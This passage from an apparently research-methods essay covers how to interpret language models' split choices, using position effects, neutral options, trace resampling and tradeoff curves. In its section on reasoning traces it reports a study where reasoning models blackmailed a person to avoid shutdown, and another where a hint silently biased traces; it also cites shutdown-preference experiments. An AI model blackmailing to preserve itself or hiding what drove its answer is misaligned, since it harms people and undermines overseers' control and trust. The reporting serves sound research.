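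In the game, the models' use of the tool also hints at when they treat a choice as a tie. Gemma 4 requested a random number in 98% of decisions at $k = 2$, where the prizes were symmetric, but in only 7% at $k = 4$ and $k = 8$, where they weren't. Haiku requested one in nearly every decision, whatever the prizes, and its choices came close to the equilibrium. An even split from Haiku at $k = 8$ is a strategy for staying unpredictable, even though one of its prizes is much larger than the rest. A 50/50 split therefore need not come from indifference, and an indifferent model may still choose one option more often.

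In studies of plain coin flips, models randomise poorly, and the wording of the prompt affects how poorly. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, asked Llama 3.1 70B for a 0 or a 1 with a stated probability, 100 times for each of 101 probabilities. When the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, the model produced too many 1s, with an average error of about 25 percentage points. Stating both probabilities in the best order halved the error to about 12 points. Asking for longer reasoning did not reliably help across models. Xiao and colleagues also describe a study by Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), who found that models reproduce human biases in imagined coin flips and often amplify them.

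Xiao and colleagues reduced the error by changing the model's task. Their program flips a fair coin to get a 0 or 1, and the model decides whether to accept the result, given the target probability. If the model rejects it, the program flips again. Averaged over four wordings, Llama's error fell from about 20 percentage points to 6. The model still accepted and rejected imperfectly, but this distorted the result much less than its own coin flips did.

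### Does "always pick A" express indifference?

Mazeika and colleagues argue that a strong order effect can be a sign of indifference. When GPT-4o had no clear preference between two outcomes, it often answered A regardless of which outcome was listed as A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured B. They hypothesise that a model with no preference, when forced to answer, uses one letter as a placeholder. If so, averaging over the two orders gives 50/50 for a model that always answers A, which is the right value for indifference.

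They illustrate this with a choice between \$3,000 and a car. GPT-4o answered A in both orders, so its choice switched between the money and the car when the options swapped places. In both orders, it chose the money when the offer was \$10,000 and the car when the offer was \$1,000. The model clearly responds to the amount of money, and it probably values the two options equally at some amount between \$1,000 and \$10,000.

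The example doesn't show that GPT-4o is indifferent at \$3,000. Suppose that being listed first adds 3 to an option's log-odds, and that the content adds $4\ln(m/3000)$ in favour of the money, where $m$ is the amount in dollars. Position then determines the likelier answer for any amount between about \$1,400 and \$6,400, because the content's effect is smaller than 3. The model is indifferent only at \$3,000, but it would also tend to pick A in both orders at \$5,000, where it prefers the money. At \$1,000 and \$10,000, it would usually choose by content, as GPT-4o did. A plain position bias therefore explains the example as well as the idea that the model picks by position to express indifference.

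Their other evidence is that utility models predict held-out choices much better after averaging over both orders, which they call strong evidence that language models use order to express indifference. But averaging removes much of the distortion from a position effect whatever its cause, so the fit should improve even if the effect doesn't reflect indifference. The result does support the weaker conclusion that order effects can coexist with consistent preferences. Averaging the orders is a sensible precaution, provided the researcher doesn't treat the resulting 50% as proof of indifference.

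Foster's results support the placeholder idea better, because at $k = 2$ the options are equivalent and the models almost always took the first one. This shows that models can behave this way when they are indifferent, but not that they are indifferent whenever they behave this way, which the argument about the car assumes. A closer test would offer \$3,100 instead of \$3,000. If "always A" meant exact indifference, GPT-4o should then choose the money in both orders.

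### Letting the model decline to choose

A more direct approach is to let the model choose an answer that means indifference. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) did this in *Randomness, Not Representation* to retest one of Mazeika and colleagues' most striking results, that GPT-4o values the lives of people from some countries more than those of people from others. The original prompts forced a choice between two outcomes. Khan and colleagues had the model compare all pairs of the same 11 countries on a four-point scale and a five-point scale. Only the five-point scale had a midpoint, labelled "No preference". They asked about each pair in both directions and repeated the comparisons three times at a temperature of 1.

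On the four-point scale, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. On the five-point scale, it chose "No preference" in every comparison, so all countries had the same score. Khan and colleagues conclude that the ranking results largely from how the question was asked rather than from a deeply ingrained bias.

The study shows that GPT-4o doesn't give the ranking when it can avoid doing so, which helps predict what it would tell a user who asks openly. The forced answers could still be meaningful. An indifferent model that always favoured the first country would give every country the same average once both directions were included. The unequal scores therefore suggest that something about the countries influenced the answers, unless three repeats were too few to average out the noise. Post-training may also have taught GPT-4o to answer that lives have equal value, and it could do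 so while still favouring some lives when forced to choose. Khan and colleagues point out that they averaged ratings, while Mazeika and colleagues estimated exchange rates from fitted utility curves, so the two studies didn't measure quite the same thing.

Models don't always take a neutral option when they get one. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to give a single donor kidney to one of two patients, using 14 scenarios from an earlier study with human participants. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. The models gave the less popular answer in only 0.2% to 6.3% of responses, compared with 17.3% for people. The researchers then added a coin flip as an option. People used it across most scenarios, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, though still far less than people.

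Four other wordings of the neutral option made little difference overall, though they changed how often Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose it. Instead of offering a coin flip, these wordings stated that both patients deserved the kidney, that neither did, that they were too similar, or that the model needed more information. To match the format of the human study, the chat history included the models' previous answers, which may have encouraged them to stay consistent.

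Both studies tested GPT-4o. It always chose "No preference" between nationalities but, like most of the models, almost never chose a coin flip to decide who got the kidney. One explanation is that age and drinking are more acceptable reasons for a decision than nationality. Another is that "No preference" only states an attitude, while a coin flip leaves a patient's life to luck. In either case, how often a model chooses a neutral option depends on what that option means in context as well as on whether the model is indifferent.

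Training can also change how often a model takes the neutral option. After Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned models on a small number of human decisions, the models' overall rate of indecision came closer to people's. But the models were undecided mainly on cases where the people had a preference.

For the nurse's dilemma, the researcher could add a third answer, such as "both choices are equally good", and measure how it changes the frequencies of the other two. If the model is indifferent in 80% of samples, in effect flipping a coin, and firmly chooses "report" in the other 20%, the new option should absorb the coin flips. That would leave about 80 neutral answers, 20 "report" and no "keep the confidence" per 100 samples. If the split instead comes from a small graded gap with logistic noise, the third option should take answers from both sides in proportion to their original shares.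 With 50 neutral answers, about 30 would be "report" and 20 "keep the confidence".

As controls, the researcher should move the neutral option between first, second and third place and try several wordings, including a coin flip. The researcher should also include the option in cases with an obvious answer, such as one where a thousand patients are in danger. If a model still selects the neutral option in those cases, its choice probably reflects avoidance of the question rather than indifference.

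### Improving one option slightly

The other test still gives the model two options but makes one of them slightly better. Decision theorists call an improved version of an option a sweetening. Someone who is indifferent between tea and coffee should prefer the tea once it is slightly discounted. Someone who is torn between two careers may remain torn after one salary rises by \$100. Thornley and colleagues call the second state a preferential gap, in which the agent neither prefers one option nor regards the two as equally good. They assume that any sweetening of either option ends indifference, while at least some sweetenings leave a preferential gap in place.

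In the nurse's case, the improvement to "report" might be that the hospital answers reports in one day instead of two. The improvement to "keep the confidence" might be a helpline number for the colleague. The researcher first has to check that the model picks each improved option over its original, for example by asking it to choose between reporting with a one-day answer and with a two-day answer. The test can proceed only if the model picks the improved version almost every time. The researcher then pairs each improved option with the original version of the other.

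| Explanation of the 60/40 split | "Report" slightly improved | "Keep the confidence" slightly improved |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | "Report" nearly every time | "Keep" nearly every time |
| Preferential gap | Can remain split | Can remain split |
| Small graded gap | "Report" slightly above 60% | "Report" slightly below 60% |

Exact indifference is easy to rule out because it predicts a jump from 60% to nearly 100%, which 20 samples would reveal. The other two explanations are harder to tell apart. If the faster reply adds 0.1 to the log-odds, a small graded gap predicts a rise from 60% to only about 62%. Detecting that rise reliably by counting answers would take roughly 6,700 samples per version, although token probabilities would show it directly for one-word answers.

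A near-even split that persists after one option is slightly improved doesn't establish a preferential gap. In a random utility model, the original and improved versions of "report" can share nearly all their random variation because they differ in only one detail. The improved version then beats the original almost every time, while each version beats "keep the confidence" only about 60% of the time. The same pattern would appear if the model couldn't rank reporting against confidentiality at all. A full stake curve uses larger improvements to show whether the share choosing "report" rises steadily.

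A model may keep splitting its choices even when one option becomes much better, if training rewarded it for randomising. Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins in small grid-shaped worlds, where pressing a button delayed shutdown and so lengthened the run. Within a series of runs, the reward for a coin shrank each time the agent chose the same run length again. The agent could not tell the runs in a series apart, so its best policy was to choose the length at random. In one test, the coin available at one length was always worth 1, while the value of the coin at the other length varied. For values from 0.1 to 10, the entropy of the choice stayed above 0.5 bits, so no split was more extreme than about 89/11. These agents could still pursue the more valuable coin within a run of a given length, but their choice between lengths was a poor guide to how much the coins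 were worth to them.

A related test is whether a model will give something up to change the odds. In one of the prompts that Cullen and colleagues used, a model faces a 65% chance of an early shutdown and a 35% chance of a late one. It can change these to 25% and 75%, but its work would then score two points lower in either case. A model with no preference about when it shuts down should decline. Across the four models, the special training lowered the share of answers in which the model accepted such a loss by 5 to 20 percentage points, compared with ordinary reward training. However, the late shutdown also allows much better work, so making the change raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5. A model could therefore make the change to get a higher score, without having any preference about shutdown itself.

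In the nurse's case, the researcher could describe a reporting system that forwards a random half of all reports, and ask whether the assistant would spend an extra hour of the nurse's time to raise that share to 90%. A model that regularly chooses to spend the hour is not treating reporting and silence as equally good, even if its answers split 60/40 when it is asked to choose between them.

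## Finding where in the reasoning the choice is made

Many models now write a reasoning trace, a text that works through the problem, before they answer the nurse. Two runs of the same prompt can produce traces that support opposite conclusions. A 60/40 split may arise while the model writes the trace, when it chooses the final answer, or partly in both steps.

### The choice probability as a sum over traces

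Let $\tau$ be one possible trace. To get the choice probability, we multiply the chance that the model writes $\tau$ by the chance that it then answers "report", and add up the results for all possible traces:

$$P(\text{report}) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau)\,P(\text{report}\mid\tau) .$$

As with free-text answers, the share of "report" among complete samples estimates this sum. The length of the traces doesn't matter, because token-by-token sampling produces each whole text with exactly the probability the model assigns it, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

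Suppose that after every reasoning trace, the final token's probabilities are 60% for reporting and 40% for keeping the confidence. The reasoning then makes no difference to the answer, and a researcher can read the 60% from the final token's probabilities after any one trace. Now suppose that 60% of traces make a firm case for reporting and the other 40% make a firm case for keeping the confidence. The model still chooses reporting 60% of the time overall, but a researcher who reads the final token's probabilities after a single trace finds nearly 100% or nearly zero for reporting. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example from GPT-3.5. On one question, the model's confidence in its final answer was about 40% at the first token of the response and about 100% at the last.

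To find out which case applies, the researcher can save 50 traces, sample the final answer 20 times after each, and split the variance of 0.24 as was done earlier for prompt versions. All of it lies within traces if the trace has no effect on the answer, and between traces if the trace fully determines the answer.

Temperature has no simple effect on the final split because it changes both factors in the sum. When the traces are firm, only the temperature during the reasoning matters much, and it can move the share of "report" in either direction, as in the earlier example with two openings. The single trace produced at temperature zero may be very rare in ordinary sampling. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.45 at every step, sampling matches that trace for its first ten tokens only about once in 2,900 runs.

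With an open model, a researcher can sample the reasoning traces at temperature 1 and only the final token at temperature 0. A 60/40 split will stay at 60/40 if it comes from firm traces, but become 100/0 if it comes from the final token.

### Resampling from partial traces

To find where in a trace the model settles on its answer, the researcher cuts the saved trace after the first sentence and has the model write the rest 100 times. The share of these continuations that end in "report" is the choice probability given that opening. Repeating this for each later cut gives a curve of the choice probability over the trace. The table shows an invented example for the nurse's dilemma.

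| Last sentence before the cut | "Report" in 100 continuations |
|---|---|
| (No reasoning yet) | 60% |
| "The nurse told me this in confidence." | 60% |
| "An impaired colleague could kill a patient tonight." | 95% |
| "Reporting may end a friendship." | 93% |
| "Still, the patients can't protect themselves." | 97% |
| "So the nurse should report." | 100% |

The sentence about tonight's danger accounts for nearly all of the change in the answer. With 100 continuations, the 95% interval is about 50–69% before it and 89–98% after it, so the jump is far larger than the sampling error. The drop to 93% is small enough to be sampling error. The later sentences hardly change the answer, even though they read like arguments.

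We can also use the curve to infer something about the traces the model didn't write this time. The 60% just before the jump is an average over all possible continuations. If half of them mention the danger at this point and then reach 95%, the other half must average 25%, because $0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.6$. In this example, the 60/40 split mostly reflects how often the model brings up the danger early on, so it isn't evidence that the model compared the two values and narrowly favored safety.

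Resampling gives better evidence than reading the trace because it works like a randomised experiment. The text before the cut is the same in every run, and a random draw determines what follows. If runs with the sentence about danger end in "report" more often than runs without it, the sentence caused the difference. The experiment doesn't show whether the sentence's meaning or some incidental word in it was responsible.

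Bigelow and colleagues did this token by token. They started from one greedily decoded response to each question. At every position they took each alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten of them, and had GPT-3.5 finish the text 30 times from each. They call a token a forking token if replacing it with a probable alternative leads to a very different outcome. In a question about an actress, the correct answer was the most common outcome until the 34th token, where the model named the wrong person. From then on, nearly all continuations ended in the wrong answer. Some forking tokens seem unimportant, such as an opening parenthesis.

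The study covered seven tasks with 30 questions each. The share of questions with at least one abrupt change ranged from zero, in a task about tracking a coin, to 63%, in one about joining the last letters of four names. But a curve can have no jumps even if the model could have drawn a token that changed the outcome. Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the chance that a response reaches its end without drawing a token that would have changed the outcome drastically. It averaged only 13% to 33% depending on the task, and 20% in the coin task, where no question had an abrupt change. A researcher who studies the nurse's dilemma should therefore cut many traces, not just one. These rates may not apply to newer models or to dilemmas, because GPT-3.5 is an old model with no special training in reasoning and none of the tasks involved a conflict of values.

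Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied the method to whole sentences in a small reasoning model. They used ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25–75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences. At each sentence, they compared interrupting the model to force a final answer with letting it write the rest of the trace.

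Calculations appeared to matter most with the forced-answer method, but with resampling the largest effects came from sentences that set out a plan or went back on an earlier step. Bogdan and colleagues explain that a calculation can be necessary for the answer yet bound to happen once the plan is in place.

The same could happen with the nurse. Suppose the model always discusses confidentiality first and patients second. If the researcher forces an answer after the first paragraph, the model might answer "keep the confidence" 80% of the time, even though it ends in "report" 60% of the time when allowed to finish reasoning from that point. The forced answers would make the paragraph about patients look like a turning point, when the model was going to write it anyway.

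The closest published parallel to the nurse's split is a hiring decision in Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*. They asked the model Qwen3-8B whether to interview a candidate for an IT job, and selected eight prompts on which its answers varied. It said yes 46.3% of the time on average. Because they wanted to know which kinds of sentence matter in general, they generated 500 traces for each résumé and candidate name and resampled only once from every sentence. They then grouped similar sentences and calculated the average effect of each group $C$:

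$$\text{Effect}(C) = \operatorname*{average}_{s_i \in C}\big[P(\text{yes}\mid s_1,\dots,s_i) - P(\text{yes}\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})\big] .$$

Sentences that called the candidate overqualified were among the most common of those that pushed strongly towards "no". For the nurse's dilemma, the same calculation would show how much sentences about danger raise the share of "report" answers and how much sentences about trust lower it.

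### Could the trace rationalise a choice already made?

Before the first token, the model's internal state is the same in every run of a prompt, apart from tiny differences in the server's arithmetic. If the prompt has a real 60/40 split, nothing in that state could separate the runs that will end in "report" from the rest, so the best possible prediction at that point is right only 60% of the time. For such a prompt, the common objection that the model settles on an answer before it starts to reason, and only makes up a justification in the trace, can't be quite right.

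The objection is more plausible for near-unanimous answers, where the prompt alone may determine the outcome. It also applies to the reasoning after an early fork. In the invented trace, everything after the sentence about danger could be a defence of an answer that the sentence had almost settled.

Macar and colleagues found a case where a stated reason had little effect on a model's decision. In a test scenario, four reasoning models could blackmail a person to avoid being shut down, and some traces contained statements that the model's own survival came first. The researchers took 20 traces per model that led to blackmail and resampled 100 times from each sentence. A removed idea often came back a few sentences later, so they kept resampling until it stayed away. Statements about survival were the easiest to remove, and removing them had almost no effect on the final decision. Sentences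 that laid out a plan had a larger effect. Someone who only read the traces could easily have concluded that self-preservation drove the blackmail.

A trace can also cause the answer without mentioning what influenced the trace. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues told a model that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer to an exam question. They picked 40 questions on which this hint raised the rate of that answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose a trace that gave the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint, then pasted longer and longer pieces of it into a prompt without the hint. The model gave the hinted answer more often as the pieces got longer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The traces did help cause the answer, but the hint had biased them throughout. For example, the word "Wait", which often signals a second look,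 appeared 30% less often with the hint.

Option order could tilt a trace in the same way. A researcher can test this by pasting traces written when "report" was listed first into prompts where it is listed second. If "report" keeps the advantage it gained from being listed first, option order affects the choice at least partly through the reasoning. A trace that mentions only patients and trust would then be no evidence against a position effect.

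Another way to test whether reasoning matters is to vary whether it comes before or after the decision. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, using 640 versions of a trolley problem in which a self-driving car can save only one of two groups. In the 320 cases with groups of unequal size, the models saved the larger group 79.2% of the time when they reasoned first and 64.1% when they decided first and then explained. An explanation written after the decision can't have caused it, so writing the reasoning first raised the rate by about 15 percentage points.

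The stated reasons also changed. A second model sorted them into 16 rationales, some consequentialist (about outcomes, such as the number of lives saved) and some deontological (about duties and principles, such as protecting the vulnerable). On a scale from −1 for purely deontological to +1 for purely consequentialist, explanations given after the decision averaged 0.230, and reasoning before it averaged 0.052. So models that reasoned first saved more people while referring less to outcomes. The classification may partly explain this, because treating all lives as equal counts as a deontological rationale, yet models that used it more also tended to save the larger group more often.

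Samway and colleagues found that rationales given before a decision tracked the models' choices much more closely than rationales given afterwards. They suggest that reasoning before a decision is more faithful, but say they can't establish causality. Because their correlations compare whole models, the results can't show that a given reason changed a given answer. Resampling within reasoning traces would be the natural next step.

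When Didenko and colleagues switched on reasoning in five models on the cultural-values benchmark GYROval, the choices matched those made without reasoning on 90% to 97% of items. Reasoning may still have changed the probabilities, because the baseline answers were generated at temperature zero, where a model with a 60% probability of answering "report" in one word gives that answer every time. Reasoning could raise that probability to 95% or lower it to 55% without changing the likelier answer. High agreement also doesn't distinguish a model that defends its first answer from one that reaches the same answer by a sound argument.

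Didenko and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the model's choice from a numerical summary of its trace. It was right 85.4% of the time, and its balanced accuracy, on which always guessing the more common choice scores 50%, was 81.2%. The traces clearly contain information about the choice, but this is a weak result because most traces probably contain the conclusion, or hints of it, near the end. The traces also reveal the scenario, which alone may predict the answer if the model nearly always answers that scenario the same way. A better test would give the classifier only the opening sentences of many traces, all from the nurse's prompt.

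### When is it fair to say that the model weighs the values?

Before we say that the model weighed patient safety against confidentiality in a run, we can check that both values come up in its reasoning, that changing either consideration shifts the chance of "report" in the expected direction, and that the answer depends on that reasoning.

A model can have a 60/40 split without meeting the first condition. If 60% of its traces cover only the danger and 40% cover only the nurse's trust, both values appear in the pooled data, but the model never compares them in a single run. Counting the traces that mention both values isn't enough to show that the model compares them, because it may have learned to list both sides of every dilemma and then answer on other grounds.

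For the second condition, the researcher edits the reasoning. Replacing a sentence about grave danger with one about slight danger should make "report" less likely, and weakening the point about trust should make it more likely. The result depends heavily on how the researcher makes the edit. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubts or ethical concerns into traces about blackmail and whistleblowing. Sentences written by hand or copied from other traces changed the outcome very little. The effects were much larger when the researchers instead had the model generate many continuations from the same point and picked ones with the intended meaning. Some of these continuations eliminated the behaviour completely.

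A null result from a handwritten edit is therefore poor evidence that a consideration has no effect on the model's choice. The model may have continued as before because the new sentence was out of place. The larger effects of sentences the model writes itself are also hard to interpret, because such a sentence may introduce a new plan along with the doubt. The researcher should compare several sentences with the same meaning.

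Resampling traces and pasting them into other prompts both test the third condition. Together, the tests could support a fairly strong claim about the nurse's assistant, for instance that it brings up both values in most runs and that strengthening either one shifts its answer. They still wouldn't measure the size of the weights or show what happens inside the network between one token and the next.

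### Is sampling ever choosing?

Some philosophers would reject the word "weighing" even for a model that passed all these tests. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that commits itself to its actions. He argues that commitment requires thoughts that are about something for the agent itself (intrinsic intentionality). A thermometer reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and Keshet thinks the same is true of a language model's output. He also argues that models can't regard their outputs as their own actions, and so lack the kind of free will that responsibility requires.

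On this view, the assistant couldn't have chosen differently in the 40 runs where it keeps the confidence. Sampling adds randomness, and randomness doesn't make an outcome anyone's choice. Keshet says that reasoning traces don't change this, because the model produces them by the same process and doesn't recognise the reasons in them as reasons. He gives the example of a model that insists on keeping promises in one context, justifies breaking them in another, and can't reconcile the two. The nurse's assistant does something similar when it gives two nurses opposite advice and argues confidently for each.

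A functionalist, who defines mental states by what causes them and what they cause, would reply that a process weighs the considerations on both sides if each one pushes the outcome in its own direction by an amount that depends on its strength. This holds even if the system has no point of view and the last step includes a random draw. The functionalist can agree that a bare coin flip isn't a choice, because the considerations don't affect how the coin lands.

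Keshet answers that matching inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. That may be right about responsibility, which is his subject, but a researcher can estimate how many patients offset one broken confidence without blaming or praising the assistant. His argument also relies less on randomness than the title suggests. He doesn't think free will depends on unpredictability, and he would deny that a model chooses even at temperature zero.

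Keshet's claim that statistical correlations, not reasons, govern a model's outputs can be partly tested. If the assistant stops recommending a report when the danger is removed from its reasoning trace, its answer responds to the danger, at least functionally. His account of training is incomplete for the assistants people use. He describes models that learn to predict human text and sample only after training, but in reward training developers score responses that the model itself has sampled. Its tendency to recommend reporting can therefore depend on how such recommendations scored, although this doesn't give the model commitments.

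## Varying the stakes to estimate a tradeoff

The tests so far can show that a 60/40 split depends on the content of the options, but not how many endangered patients offset one broken confidence. To estimate that number, the researcher varies how many patients are at risk in the nurse's message, samples answers to each version and fits a curve to the results.

### The curve and its crossing point

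Let $x$ be the number of patients at risk. The simplest curve is a straight line in the log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{report})}{P(\text{keep})} = a + bx .$$

Each additional patient adds $b$ to the log-odds, and $a$ is the log-odds when nobody is at risk. In the graded-gap account, $a = -\beta w_C$ and $b = \beta w_S$. The two options are equally likely at the crossing point, $x^* = -a/b = w_C/w_S$, which does not depend on the precision $\beta$.

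A frequency from a single prompt gives one equation for two unknowns, so very different weights can produce the same 60%. Frequencies at two levels of stakes are enough to solve for $a$ and $b$, but more levels are needed to check that the relationship is linear. If the fit gives $a = -2$ and $b = 0.5$, the frequency is 50% at 4 patients and reaches 60% at about 4.8.

Halving the sampling temperature for a one-word answer doubles both coefficients, so $-2 + 0.5x$ becomes $-4 + x$. The crossing point stays at $x = 4$, but at every other value of $x$ the more likely answer becomes even more likely.

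| Patients at risk | "Report" at temperature 1 | "Report" at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27% | 12% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 4.8 | 60% | 69% |
| 6 | 73% | 88% |
| 8 | 88% | 98% |

Sampling 50 answers at each whole number from one to eight patients takes 400 calls. If the line above is correct, the 95% interval for the crossing point is about 3.5 to 4.5. The same 400 calls on one prompt would estimate its choice probability to within five percentage points but would not locate the crossing point. A small pilot helps, as does concentrating the samples on stakes near the crossing point. The information in a sample is proportional to $p(1-p)$, as Buchanan and Foster note, so other things equal, a prompt with a 98/2 split gives less than a tenth as much information as one with an even split.

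### Slopes, steps, flat lines and reversals

Software will fit a line to almost any set of frequencies, so the researcher should look at the raw shares first. Four patterns are common, and the obvious interpretation of each can be wrong.

| Shape | Usual reading | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth slope | The model trades one value against the other | Reasoning traces that each apply a firm threshold, but at different points |
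| Step | The model follows a firm rule or threshold | Widely spaced stakes or a low temperature |
| Flat line | The model ignores the stakes | A crossing point outside the tested range |
| Reversal | The model misreads an item on the scale | A refusal or a different rule in extreme cases |

If a model still chooses one option 60% of the time as the number of patients rises, this suggests that the split comes from coin flips, option order or two firm rankings. With a small graded preference, the rate would change as patients were added.

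Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) found all four shapes with a simple game in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* A model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, with the stated goal of maximising points. In one version, picking 3 also brings a momentary feeling of pain. The prompt gives its intensity as a number from 1 to 10 or as one of eight descriptions, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". In the other version, picking 2 brings pleasure. Nine models played 50 times at each intensity, at a temperature of 1. When the game involved no pain or pleasure, all nine picked 3 every time.

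With numbered pain levels, each additional level lowered Llama 3.1 405B's log-odds of picking 3 by 0.86, a fairly gradual slope. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's log-odds fell by 2.79 per level, so its share of 3s dropped from about 94% one level below the crossing point to 6% one level above it. On a scale of whole numbers, a slope this steep is hard to distinguish from a step. With the verbal scale, Claude's answers formed a perfect step, unanimous on either side. A logistic fit to such answers has no finite slope, because a steeper curve always fits better. The data show only which two descriptions the crossing point lies between.

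Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain at every intensity and almost always took the points over the pleasure. Keeling and colleagues suggest that safety training may override a graded sensitivity to pain. A simpler explanation is also possible, because a model gives up only one point by avoiding the pain. It might accept mild pain for 100 points but refuse it for one, so the crossing point could lie below the mildest pain in the test.

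A model's behaviour can also change while its curve stays flat. Keeling and colleagues counted refusals together with answers of 1 and 2. On the verbal pain scale, Claude 3 Opus never took the three points, so its curve is flat. But it refused to play in 2% of runs at "intense" pain and in more than three quarters at "extremely intense" pain.

Command R+ showed the clearest reversal. It chose the points less often as the pain grew, then went back to choosing them when the pain was "excruciating". Keeling and colleagues had intended this word to be the top of the scale, but they think the model didn't place it there. The fitted slope was still clearly negative, so a researcher who looked only at the regression would have missed the reversal. This is a reason to vary the number of patients in the nurse's dilemma instead of switching between words such as "serious" and "grave".

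These crossing points don't purely measure how much a model dislikes pain, because the prompt states a goal and a model that accepts pain for a point may simply be following the instruction. Keeling and colleagues treat the tradeoffs only as support for the hypothesis that some models represent the motivational force of pain and pleasure in degrees, not as a test of whether models feel anything. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) extends the experiment to rewards and penalties described without the words "pain" and "pleasure", which helps to check how much the results depend on those words.

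### Exchange rates between two attributes

The crossing point has a weakness even when the line fits well. It depends on $a$, and $a$ absorbs everything else that favours one answer, including any habit attached to the word "report". Varying a second attribute solves this. Let $y$ be the number of people whose confidences a report would break, and suppose the fitted line is

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{report})}{P(\text{keep})} = -0.5 + 0.5x - 1.5y .$$

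With one confidence at stake, this is the earlier line, with its crossing point of 4. The exchange rate is the ratio of the coefficients, $1.5/0.5 = 3$, so each additional confidence offsets three patients. The fourth patient at the crossing point offsets the constant of −0.5, a lean towards silence that doesn't depend on how many confidences are at stake. If a change of wording removed that lean, the crossing point would fall to 3 and the exchange rate would stay the same. Halving the temperature doubles all three coefficients, which changes neither the crossing point nor the exchange rate.

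The two attributes have to vary independently. If every prompt with more patients also has more confidences, the data can't show which of the two changed the answer.

Researchers first used this kind of model on people. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applies it to the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. For each outcome, the model takes features such as how many of those spared are old, young or doctors, multiplies each count by a weight, and adds up the results. The difference between the two totals then goes through the same logistic function as the nurse's $\beta\Delta$, with $\beta$ fixed at 1. A person who answers more consistently therefore gets larger weights on everything, so only the ratios between weights are comparable across people.

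A visitor typically answers 13 dilemmas, which is too few to estimate 18 weights. Kim and colleagues therefore assume that each person's weights vary around a group average, so that other people's answers help estimate them. They fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. The predictions improved as the sample grew from 4 to 128 people. People also took longer over dilemmas where the fitted probability of each choice was close to 50%, which suggests that the estimated gaps reflect how hard the choices were. A researcher studying one language model doesn't need to pool data across respondents, because the model can answer as many dilemmas as the budget allows.

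### Risk aversion in twelve models

The economic study by Buchanan and Foster shows why the ratio matters. They describe the value of a portfolio as $V = \mu - rR$, where $\mu$ is the expected return in per cent, $R$ is the squared standard deviation plus $\mu^2$, and $r$ is the model's aversion to risk. After correcting for position, they fit

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \kappa\,(\Delta\mu - r\,\Delta R),$$

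where $\Delta$ means the value for A minus the value for B, and $\kappa$ is the scale that converts value into log-odds. Dividing the coefficient on $R$ by the one on $\mu$ removes $\kappa$ and leaves $r$, apart from the sign.

All twelve models were risk averse, with $r$ between 0.0031 and 0.0114. The scale varied much more, from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.482 for Gemma 4 31B, so a single frequency can rank models by risk aversion in the wrong order. For example, suppose a safe portfolio has a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a risky one has 10% and 30%. The published estimates imply that Qwen3-8B picks the risky portfolio about 67% of the time and Gemma 4 about 90%. Yet Gemma 4 is the more risk averse of the two, with an $r$ of about 0.004 compared with Qwen's 0.0031. It picks the risky portfolio more often because its scale is nearly five times as large.

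Buchanan and Foster also tested the method on models whose value weights they knew. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to choose with a target $r$ of 0.0001 and 0.0045, then estimated $r$ from portfolio pairs outside the training data, getting 0.000087 and 0.00456. They report that both targets lie within the 95% intervals, but by their own standard errors, each target is more than three standard errors from its estimate, well outside the interval. The estimates still miss the targets by only about 13% and 1%. This is good evidence that the method recovers a tradeoff that follows the formula, but it doesn't establish that ordinary models follow it, because the researchers trained these copies to do so.

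The formula fit ordinary open models closely, explaining 89% to 98% of the variation in their log-odds. However, adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others shifted the odds between those two in every model, when it should have left them unchanged, which raises doubts about the scale. Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's preferences are fairly stable in order but not in intensity. An exchange rate estimated from two-option prompts may not hold when the model has more options.

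### Prices for hotel rooms

If one of the attributes is money, the exchange rate is what economists call willingness to pay. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, asked three models to choose hotel rooms for a user. The rooms differed in view, floor, club access, minibar, smartphone, cancellation terms and price, which ranged from HK\$1,600 to HK\$3,200 a night. Each model chose between the rooms in 240 random pairs, and then again with the rooms in the opposite order. The willingness to pay for an attribute is its coefficient divided by the price coefficient, with the sign reversed.

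| | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Human guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Club access | HK\$1,874 | HK\$1,349 | HK\$849 | HK\$437 |
| Harbour view | HK\$511 | HK\$116 | HK\$264 | HK\$771 |
| Free cancellation | HK\$1,616 | HK\$712 | HK\$439 | HK\$122 |

The human figures come from Masiero and colleagues' 2015 study of a hotel in Hong Kong. Gemini's estimated willingness to pay for club access was less than half of Llama's, although its coefficient for club access was about five times as large (9.94 versus 1.94). The conversion to money divides this coefficient by the price coefficient, and Gemini's price coefficient was more than eleven times as large as Llama's.

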